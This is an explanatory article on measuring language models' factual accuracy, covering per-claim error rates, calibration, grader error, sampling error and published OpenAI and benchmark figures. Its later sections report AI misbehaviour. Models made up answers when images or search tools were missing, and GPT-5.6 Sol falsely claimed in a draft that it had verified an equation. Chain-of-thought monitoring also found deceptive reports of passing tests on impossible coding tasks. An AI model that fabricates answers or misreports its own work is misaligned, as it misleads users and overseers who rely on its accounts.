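# How reliable are language models' factual claims, and what does 98 percent accuracy per claim imply for long chains of reasoning?

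## What do "98 percent accurate" and "well calibrated" mean?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true, so it produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, and the false ones may read just as well.

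Reasoning models write by the same procedure, but they produce a long working-out, called the chain of thought, before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, explains that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) teaches such models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these models have become mainstream since January 2025 and do much better on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. Their working-out is an example of a reasoning chain, a sequence of steps in which later steps may rely on earlier ones.

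A model that is right in 98 of every 100 claims will make about 20 false claims in a thousand. The questions are how many false claims to expect from such a model, whether they matter to its conclusions, and whether a reader can use the model's confidence to identify them. The 98 percent is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. Nobody could measure it as a constant of any model, because a model has no single accuracy rate.

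### Claims, responses and questions

A claim is one statement that someone can judge true or false on its own. The table below splits an invented five-sentence answer to the question "What is the Eiffel Tower?" into claims.

| Sentence in the answer | Claims, with verdicts |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889. | It stands in Paris (true). It opened in 1889 (true). |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair. | Eiffel's company built it (true). The occasion was a world's fair (true). |
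| Rivets hold its steel frame together. | Rivets hold the frame together (true). The frame is steel (false: it is wrought iron). |
| It was the world's tallest structure until the Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930. | It was once the world's tallest structure (true). The Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930 (true). |
| The City of Paris owns it, and it has three levels for visitors. | The City of Paris owns it (true). It has three levels for visitors (true). |

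Nine of the ten claims are true, so this answer's per-claim accuracy is 90 percent. Per-claim accuracy is the share of a model's claims that are true on a stated set of prompts (the texts that users type in), so a real measurement pools the claims from many answers. Min and colleagues introduced a widely used version of the method in 2023. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), a program breaks the text into "atomic facts" and checks each one separately against a trusted source. The result depends somewhat on how finely the program divides the text. If the Chrysler Building claim were counted as two, one about the building and one about the year, the score would be 10 out of 11.

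The response-level error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. By that count, the Eiffel Tower answer is faulty despite its nine true claims. Neither error rate determines the other. Suppose ten answers make ten claims each, and 98 of the 100 claims are true. The response-level error rate is 20 percent if the two false claims are in different answers and 10 percent if they are in the same answer. Counting individual claims also has a practical advantage. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that a grader, the person or model that decides what is true, tends to miss an isolated error among correct sentences when judging a response as a whole.

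OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per response for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled. Of the model's claims, 4.5 percent were incorrect, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The two rates are similar only because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response rate excludes them. The average response contained 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5 percent error rate means roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. Most of those errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

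Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is another measure, counted per question. SimpleQA consists of factual questions with short answers. A model can answer each one correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, which means declining to answer or writing that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on it. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. Over all questions, o4-mini was two points more accurate, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Over only the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was more accurate, with about 46 percent right compared with about 24 percent for o4-mini. A statement that a model is "98 percent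 accurate" could refer to any of these measures.

### The conditions behind a rate

Whatever the unit, a rate describes a model on a set of prompts under given conditions. The most obvious condition is web search, which adds its results to the text from which the model writes. The error rates that OpenAI published for GPT-5 span a factor of fifty. The lowest is from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-5 with browsing got 0.8 percent of claims about people or places wrong on that benchmark. On the ChatGPT prompts, gpt-5-thinking with browsing had the 4.5 percent error rate given above. On SimpleQA, the same model without web access answered 40 percent of the questions wrong. Part of that spread comes from counting questions in one case and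 claims in the others, but the prompts and web access also differed. An assumed error rate of 2 percent would fall between the LongFact and ChatGPT figures.

Testers sometimes choose prompts because models fail on them. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its newer flagship model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It counted a response as faulty if it contained any error. OpenAI expects the resulting error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use and cautions against reading them as production figures.

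Rates this small are also unstable. OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from archived copies of the page, that the figure had dropped to 2 percent later the same afternoon and was back at 4.2 percent by the following evening. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size would hardly matter for a score of 60 percent, but a drop from 98 to 96 percent accuracy doubles the number of false claims per thousand from 20 to 40.

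The Astra figure probably does not measure factual accuracy. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but published "hallucination rates" count very different things. OpenAI does not define the benchmark in its table of results, but its announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which looks for misleading claims about what the model can do. OpenAI also says that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor to misdescribe its capabilities, which fits the predecessor's score of 12.2 percent. If this evaluation is the benchmark in the table, neither 2 percent nor 4.2 percent is evidence of how often Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

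### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

An accuracy rate describes a whole body of claims, while confidence is the probability that a single claim or answer is right. Researchers often obtain it by asking the model to write a number next to its answer, called its stated confidence. The model's next-token probabilities measure something different, since a token can be a very likely continuation of a false sentence.

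Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Ana, a weather forecaster, says "70 percent chance of rain" on a hundred different days. If it rains on 70 of them, she is well calibrated. A single dry day can't show whether she is, because she expected 30 of them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) applies the same standard to language models. When a model assigns a probability of 80 percent, it should be correct 80 percent of the time.

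Ana can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain every day, nobody can learn from her which days to take an umbrella. Her colleague Ben forecasts the same hundred days. He says 90 percent on 60 of them, and it rains on 54 of those. He says 40 percent on the other 40, and it rains on 16. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but his forecasts also separate the wetter days from the drier ones. This quality is called discrimination. In a language model, it is the degree to which the model gives true claims higher confidence than false ones.

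Discrimination can exist without calibration, too. A third forecaster, Chloe, says 52 percent before every wet day and 51 percent before every dry one. Her numbers are badly off as probabilities, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to predict the rain without error.

If a language model in Ana's place assigns 98 percent confidence to each of a thousand claims, and 980 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated. But a reader can't use the confidence levels to find the 20 false claims, because they are the same for all thousand.

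Actual models often fall short of even Ana's standard. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and found an average stated confidence of 88 percent but an accuracy of 79 percent. Calibration also varied with the questions. One test gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess would fall within a certain margin. For a margin of one year either way, their average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the actual probability, from life tables, was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. Because the same models were overconfident on the hard version of a task and underconfident on the easy one, "well calibrated", like "98 percent accurate", describes a model only on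 a particular set of prompts.

### Factual claims and inferential steps

The claims in the Eiffel Tower answer are statements about the world, and a grader can look them up. Reasoning also contains inferential steps, which a grader checks by asking whether they follow from what came before. Starting from that answer, a model might write that the tower opened in 1889, that the Chrysler Building overtook it in 1930, that 1930 minus 1889 is 41, and that the tower therefore held the height record for 41 years. The dates are factual claims, while the subtraction and the "therefore" are inferential steps.

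Either sort can be wrong while the other is right. If the model misremembers the opening as 1899, the subtraction gives 31, which is a correct inference from a false date. If it has both dates right but subtracts incorrectly, it draws a wrong conclusion from true facts. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of ways to grade reasoning chains, separates groundedness (whether a step is factually true, given the question and the evidence) from validity. Under the survey's stricter definition, a step is valid if the previous steps entail it; a looser one requires only that the step not contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means correct calculation. After the line 2x = 8, the step "therefore x = 4" is valid even if an earlier mistake produced the 8.

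Factual and logical steps need different checks. *SAFE* (2026), a method for verifying answers that combine facts from several passages, checks whether a factual step contradicts its passage and whether the fact appears there explicitly. For a logical step, it checks whether the calculation, comparison or inference is sound.

Published accuracy rates, such as those for GPT-5, mostly measure factual claims in finished answers, but long chains of reasoning also contain many other kinds of sentences. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorted the sentences that models wrote while solving math problems by their function. Computation was the largest group, at 32.7 percent, followed by recalling facts (including formulas and details of the problem) at 20.1 percent, planning at 15.5 percent, and expressing uncertainty (including backtracking) at 14.0 percent. About four in five sentences did something other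 than recall a fact, and some of these, such as a plan to use the area formula, are neither true nor false. The proportions would surely differ in a chain about history or law.

A model that is 98 percent accurate on statements like those about the Eiffel Tower may thus be more or less reliable at subtracting correctly or drawing conclusions that follow. Counting correct final answers does not measure the reliability of these steps either, because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues, such a count cannot distinguish a system that reliably gets its intermediate steps right from one that exploits shortcuts.

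## How is the accuracy of a model's claims measured?

To measure per-claim accuracy, researchers choose prompts, collect a model's responses and split them into claims. They drop the claims that nobody can check, look up evidence for the rest, grade each one and combine the grades into a score. The choice made at each step can move the score by many points. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to models that are long obsolete, but it gives enough detail to show how each choice affects the score.

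### Prompts and responses

Min and colleagues asked models for biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that a grader can look up. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The sample covered several regions of the world and ranged from celebrities to people who appear in hardly any text. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, so a different mix of names could have given it almost any score in between.

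Measured accuracy also depends on the length of the response. In all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that the usual opening facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. A prompt that asks for a long answer should therefore produce lower accuracy than one that asks for two sentences. *FactAlign* (2024), which presents a method of training models to be more factual, follows earlier practice and ends every test prompt by asking for as many details and examples as possible.

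Some responses contain no claims because the model declines to answer, and Min and colleagues left these out of the score. ChatGPT declined for 14 percent of the names. If its claims about those people would have been less accurate than its other claims, declining raised its score.

### Splitting responses into claims

Many sentences are only partly right, so Min and colleagues broke each sentence into atomic facts. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40 percent of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A language model, InstructGPT, produced the initial list of facts, and human annotators revised it. They split InstructGPT's facts further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent, so the division into facts is partly subjective.

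One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia named three television shows in which she had supposedly appeared. It yielded eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them:

- she has appeared in various TV shows
- she has appeared in *ASAP*
- *ASAP* stands for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party"
- *ASAP* is a TV show

It did not support her appearances in the other two shows. The last two facts were that those shows are TV shows. Splitting text into such small claims produces many easy ones, which can raise a score without making the biography more informative about its subject.

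Splitting a text into claims can also remove context that a claim needs. A grader can't check "He made his debut in 2018" without knowing who "he" is. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by one of their automatic graders, and about two came from facts that made sense only in context.

### Dropping claims

The annotators labelled the last two Garcia facts "irrelevant". Those facts only elaborate on appearances that Wikipedia does not support, so we would learn nothing about Garcia by checking them. Other irrelevant facts were about the wrong person. PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt.

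According to the instructions, annotators should remove irrelevant facts from the biography without checking them. But the published scores match the published label counts only if the irrelevant facts stay in the total. PerplexityAI's score was 71.5 percent, the share of all its facts that Wikipedia supported. Without the irrelevant facts, it would have been about 85 percent. For the Garcia sentence, the score is 50 percent with the irrelevant facts and 67 percent without them. Readers can't tell from the final percentage alone whether irrelevant facts were counted.

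Opinions are also hard to check. PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were a fact, but no one can use an encyclopedia to verify that an actor's achievements were heroic. A method that drops such sentences measures only the checkable part of a response, which may be most of a biography but much less of a page of advice.

### Looking up evidence

Min and colleagues graded facts by whether the English Wikipedia supported them, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. To see how often this happened, they took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had given about little-known people and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the author Hibo Wardere. Thirty facts are too few for a precise rate, but the bias from using a narrow source always makes a model look less accurate than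 it is.

A search engine gives a grader more sources to check than a fixed reference text does. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the LongFact benchmark and an automatic grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which looks for evidence with Google Search. (It is unrelated to the 2026 method also called SAFE.) *HalluLens* (2025) instead uses a fixed body of reference text in its test of long answers, because it aims to find departures from what the model saw in training. The two approaches can give different verdicts on the same sentence. If a model names someone as the current minister who left office last month, a live search shows that the claim is out of date, while a fixed reference from the time of training supports it.

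The source a grader checks claims against can affect how many errors it finds. To save money, *FactAlign* replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in this grader and reports very little effect on the outcome. The two versions' counts of supported claims per response had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82. Correlation also measures only whether the counts rise and fall together, so one version could consistently find twice as many errors as the other. Such a gap matters little when ranking models, but a lot when deciding whether 2 percent or 4 percent of a model's claims are false.

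### Grading

The human graders in the 2023 study were freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test. Two graders independently checked each fact in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96 percent of InstructGPT's facts, 90 percent of ChatGPT's and 88 percent of PerplexityAI's. About a fifth of the disagreements were mistakes, and in most of the others either verdict was defensible. For instance, Boseman once produced a music video, and the graders disagreed about whether that made him "a producer".

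*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates the method's three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. The Boseman case violates the first assumption. Such cases matter little when a model gets 40 percent of its facts wrong, but when it gets 2 percent wrong, disputes over one claim in fifty could account for the entire measured error rate.

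Human grading cost about 4 dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic graders. One version retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model along with the fact and the question "True or False?" For each of the three systems, at least one automatic grader produced a score within 2 percentage points of the human one. The paper reports this gap as an "error rate" of under 2 percent, but it compares total scores and doesn't measure how often the grader was right about a single fact.

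Human graders scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3 percent. A grader based on the small model LLaMA gave them 58.7 percent, while one based on ChatGPT gave them 65.1 percent, although it was better at recognising individual unsupported facts. The ChatGPT grader's errors were mostly accepting facts that it should have rejected. The LLaMA grader made more errors, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. They did not cancel out as well for PerplexityAI's biographies, which the same grader scored almost 10 points too low.

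### Combining the grades

The simplest measure is the share of all claims that are true. Min and colleagues instead scored each response and averaged the scores. Suppose a model writes one response with five claims, all true, and another with 45 claims, of which 36 are true. The responses score 100 and 80 percent, so the average is 90 percent, but only 41 of the 50 claims, or 82 percent, are true. Averaging over responses gives a model a higher score than pooling its claims when its longer responses tend to be less accurate.

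Neither figure falls when a model leaves things out. A biography that contains one true sentence scores 100 percent. LongFact therefore uses F1@K, which combines precision (the share of claims with support) with recall (the number of supported claims divided by K, the desired number of facts, up to a maximum of 100 percent). The F1 score is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. With K set at 100, a response with 49 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 98 percent, a recall of 49 percent and a score of about 65 percent. A response with 90 supported claims out of 100 scores 90 percent, although its error rate is five times as high. F1@K is a sensible way to compare how useful long answers are, but it is not an accuracy rate.

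### OpenAI's current method

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 system card for an update to its GPT-5.6 models, describes the company's current procedure, which uses three sets of prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second, like the Astra test, consists of conversations in which users had flagged errors. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI reports the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

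OpenAI chose all three sets because they cover situations where its models are most likely to hallucinate. Hard prompts make the rates unrepresentative of ordinary use, but they let developers detect an improvement with far fewer claims than they would need if errors were rare.

This rate counts any factual error, whereas the response rate for GPT-5 left out minor ones, so comparing the two would make newer models look worse than they are. The card's discussion of hallucinations gives no figure for how often the grading model is wrong, an important omission when error rates are low.

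### The effect of grader error

Suppose 2 percent of a model's claims are false, and a grader catches 70 percent of the false claims but wrongly flags 1 percent of the true ones. The table shows the results for a thousand claims.

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| True claims | 9.8 | 970.2 | 980 |
| All claims | 23.8 | 976.2 | 1,000 |

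The grader's estimated error rate, 2.4 percent, is close to the true rate because its false alarms roughly offset the errors it misses, as they did for the LLaMA grader. But about 41 percent of its flags (9.8 of 23.8) are mistaken, and it misses 6 of the 20 false claims.

The false alarms matter so much because true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. If the same grader checked a thousand claims from a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, it would correctly flag 140 and wrongly flag 8, so only about 5 percent of its flags would be mistaken. A grader that worked well on the models of 2023 may therefore be unreliable on a much more accurate model.

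False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a new model lowers the actual rate of false claims from 2 percent to 1 percent, a 50 percent reduction, the reported rate drops from 2.4 percent to 1.7 percent, a 29 percent reduction. Even a model that never made a false claim would have a reported error rate of 1 percent.

Researchers who know how often a grader errs can correct for it:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

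In the example, this is (0.0238 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.02, or 2 percent. The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. If the grader actually flags 2 percent of true claims instead of 1 percent, the same reported rate of 2.4 percent implies that only about 0.6 percent of the claims are false. To tell these cases apart, people have to check a large sample of the grader's verdicts by hand, including the claims it passed.

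### Sampling error

Even if every claim is graded correctly, a measured accuracy rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of what a model might write. Suppose 490 of 500 claims are true, an accuracy of 98 percent. If the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another, the standard error is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 500, or about 0.63 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 points, either way. It therefore runs from 96.8 to 99.2 percent, which is equivalent to 8 to 32 false claims per thousand.

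The formula is only approximate when the sample contains as few as ten errors. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate, gives 96.4 to 98.9 percent. With either formula, the test can't distinguish a model that makes 15 false claims per thousand from one that makes 30. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would require about 3,000 independent claims.

Claims from the same response are rarely independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes will be wrong. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per response and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same response. Suppose the 500 claims come from 50 responses of ten claims each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 500 claims provide as much information as about 263 independent ones, and the margin of error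 grows from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study averaged about 35 facts, so 500 facts would come from only about 14 biographies. With the same correlation, they would provide as much information as about 114 independent claims.

Published margins of error also follow different conventions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, runs some tests 16 times on most models and shows an interval of one standard error either way, which is about half as wide as a 95 percent interval. Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't change the questions or correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

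### Short-answer tests that allow abstention

If each question has one short answer that the testers already know, nobody has to split the response into claims or search for evidence. AA-Omniscience, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, is a test of this kind, like SimpleQA. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

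A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. They acknowledge that GPT-5's role might favour related models. The models under test have no web access and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

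A grading model sorts the answers into four groups. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent, since "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28.

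Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. The same results give very different percentages.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct / attempted | 60 / 80 = 75% |
| Hallucination rate | incorrect / all questions not answered correctly | 20 / 40 = 50% |
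| Omniscience Index | 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions | 40 |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, among those it does not answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For example, a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50 percent answers 20 percent of all questions wrongly (50 percent of the remaining 40 percent) and abstains on the other 20 percent. Three quarters of the answers it gives are therefore right, even though its hallucination rate is 50 percent.

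Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so they affect the rate the same way abstentions do. If 10 of the 20 abstentions in the example had been partially correct answers, the rate would still be 20 / 40, or 50 percent. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate more loosely, as the incorrect share of incorrect answers and abstentions. Taken literally, this description would give 20 / 30, or 67 percent, because it leaves out partially correct answers. The formulas in the paper and on the page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, both include partially correct answers.

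The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the example now correctly answers 10 of the questions on which it abstained, giving it 70 correct answers, 20 incorrect ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, although it gives no more wrong answers than before. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still achieve a very low rate by abstaining. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1 percent, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model by current standards.

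The Omniscience Index avoids some of these problems by adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong one. A model that abstained on every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, though no model came close to abstaining that often. They suggest a future version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would raise the score in the example from 40 to 50.

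Artificial Analysis has since renamed the index "Net Score" and removed questions that had become too easy. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it than they did on the original.

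## How accurate are the claims of deployed models?

Only the company that runs a chatbot can sample its users' conversations, so the accuracy figures closest to everyday use come from these companies. OpenAI has published several sets of such figures since 2025. Outside testers have to write their own questions, and some deliberately write hard ones.

### ChatGPT conversations with web search

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared gpt-5-thinking with three other models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. The other models were gpt-5-main, a version of GPT-5 that answers quickly without reasoning at length; o3, an older reasoning model; and GPT-4o, an older quick model. The results are from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

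| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

None of the four models reached 98 percent accuracy per claim. The best, gpt-5-thinking, was right in 95.5 percent of its claims, and the worst, GPT-4o, in 87.1 percent. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't seem to be enough to make a model accurate, because o3, which does this, got almost as large a share of its claims wrong as GPT-4o, which doesn't. Within GPT-5, the share of false claims was about twice as high for gpt-5-main as for gpt-5-thinking.

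### The same model, measured again

In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and again tested its models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a grading model with web access to find errors, and again counted both incorrect claims and responses with at least one major error. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reported the values, including new ones for gpt-5-thinking. The first row below repeats the August figures for comparison.

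| Model and date of test | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine would be a weak source on its own, but OpenAI's own statements fit its figures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the company claims that responses with errors were 30 percent less common than with GPT-5.1. The drop from 8.8 to 5.8 percent is a reduction of 34 percent. (In the system card, OpenAI describes the same model more modestly as on par with its predecessors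 or slightly better.)

The two rows for gpt-5-thinking are hard to reconcile. Its per-claim accuracy was 95.5 percent in August and 98.9 percent in December, yet the share of its responses with a major error rose by half. An improvement in the model should have lowered both error rates. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the launch values, but the per-claim error rates here, 4.5 and 1.1 percent, differ by a factor of four.

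A change in the measurement is more likely. For instance, the grader may have started to split responses into more claims. If it counted 30 claims where it had once counted seven or eight, the same mistakes would produce about a quarter of the error rate per claim, while the share of responses containing an error would not change. The amount of reasoning could also have differed. For the comparison in its launch announcement, OpenAI set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a question, to the maximum. OpenAI also says that the models it used to detect errors may make errors themselves.

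The assumed 98 percent therefore falls between two published figures for gpt-5-thinking, on prompts that OpenAI describes in the same way. These figures don't show whether the model is more or less than 98 percent accurate in ordinary use.

### The effect of web search

Press reports on GPT-5.2 gave much higher hallucination rates. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites the news site Mashable, lists average rates of 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* gives the same figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 and adds that web access lowers GPT-5.2's rate to 5.8 percent.

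Neither source gives a denominator, but 5.8 percent is the share of GPT-5.2's responses with a major error in the table above, so the higher figures are almost certainly shares of responses too, measured without web search. If GPT-5.2's incorrect claims rose in proportion to its faulty responses, about 1.5 percent of its claims would be wrong without search (0.8 × 10.9 / 5.8), far fewer than the one in nine implied by reading 10.9 percent as a share of claims.

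On this reading, search cut the share of faulty responses by 57 percent for GPT-5, 31 percent for GPT-5.1 and 47 percent for GPT-5.2. Without search, GPT-5.1 was more accurate than GPT-5, but with search it was less accurate.

How much search helps depends on what the model already knows. In 2025 OpenAI tested its models with and without browsing on two sets of LongFact prompts and on the biography prompts from Min and colleagues. The gpt-5-thinking results below come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Neither chart has a stated denominator, but Human Progress reported the 0.8 percent figure as a share of claims.

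| Prompts | Errors with search | Errors without search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, particular things or people | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% |

On the LongFact prompts, gpt-5-thinking was more than 98 percent accurate even without browsing. On the biographies, some of which were of little-known people, it needed browsing to reach that accuracy. Weaker models depended on browsing more heavily. OpenAI tested seven models without browsing, and one had an error rate of 37.7 percent on biographies. None of the five models it tested with browsing exceeded 5.7 percent.

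ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent on the same biography prompts in 2023. Some of the gap between that and 96.3 percent from memory may come from a different way of grading, but the gap is too large to be entirely an artefact.

### When the information is missing

A model with search can also lack the information it needs. In December 2025, OpenAI tested how models respond in this situation by removing all the images from a benchmark of questions about images. The correct response was to point out that the image was missing, but GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer in 54 percent of cases, and in 88.8 percent when the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.1 Thinking tried to answer in about 34 percent of cases, with or without the format requirement.

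OpenAI explains the result as a conflict between instructions and honesty. A prompt that allows only a whole number rules out the reply "I can't see an image", and GPT-5.2 followed the format and made up answers. The same model has an error rate of 0.8 percent on ordinary conversations, so a model with a low average error rate can still have a very high one in situations that are rare in the sample.

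When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a browsing tool that returned only errors, the model was deceptive in 9.1 percent of cases. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Newer models seem to handle such tool failures better. In a similar test for the Astra system card, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, left this out ten times as often as Astra.

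### Claims about the model's own work

A model that writes "I ran the tests and they all passed" is making a factual claim, but a grader has to check it against a record of what the model did rather than on the web. OpenAI looked for false reports like this, and for other deception such as invented facts and citations, in large samples of ChatGPT traffic by having a program read the models' chains of thought. It found deception in 1.6 percent of cases with GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.7 percent with GPT-5.1 Thinking. On coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to be impossible, GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse, with a rate of 25.6 percent compared with 17.6 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

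OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its own reasoning showed that it had not. When a user challenged it, the model found that its program had simply been given the expected result. Looking up the equation, which may well have been right, would not have revealed this error.

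The 4.2 percent hallucination rate in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra probably belongs here too, since it seems to concern the model's claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI lists the benchmark in a table headed "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions, rather than with the science or professional benchmarks.

The main alternative is the test of user-flagged conversations in Astra's system card, which does measure factual errors, but its result is hard to believe. If it is right, Astra made no error of any size in about 96 percent of its responses to conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had got facts wrong in them. By comparison, GPT-5.2 made major errors in 5.8 percent of its responses to ordinary conversations.

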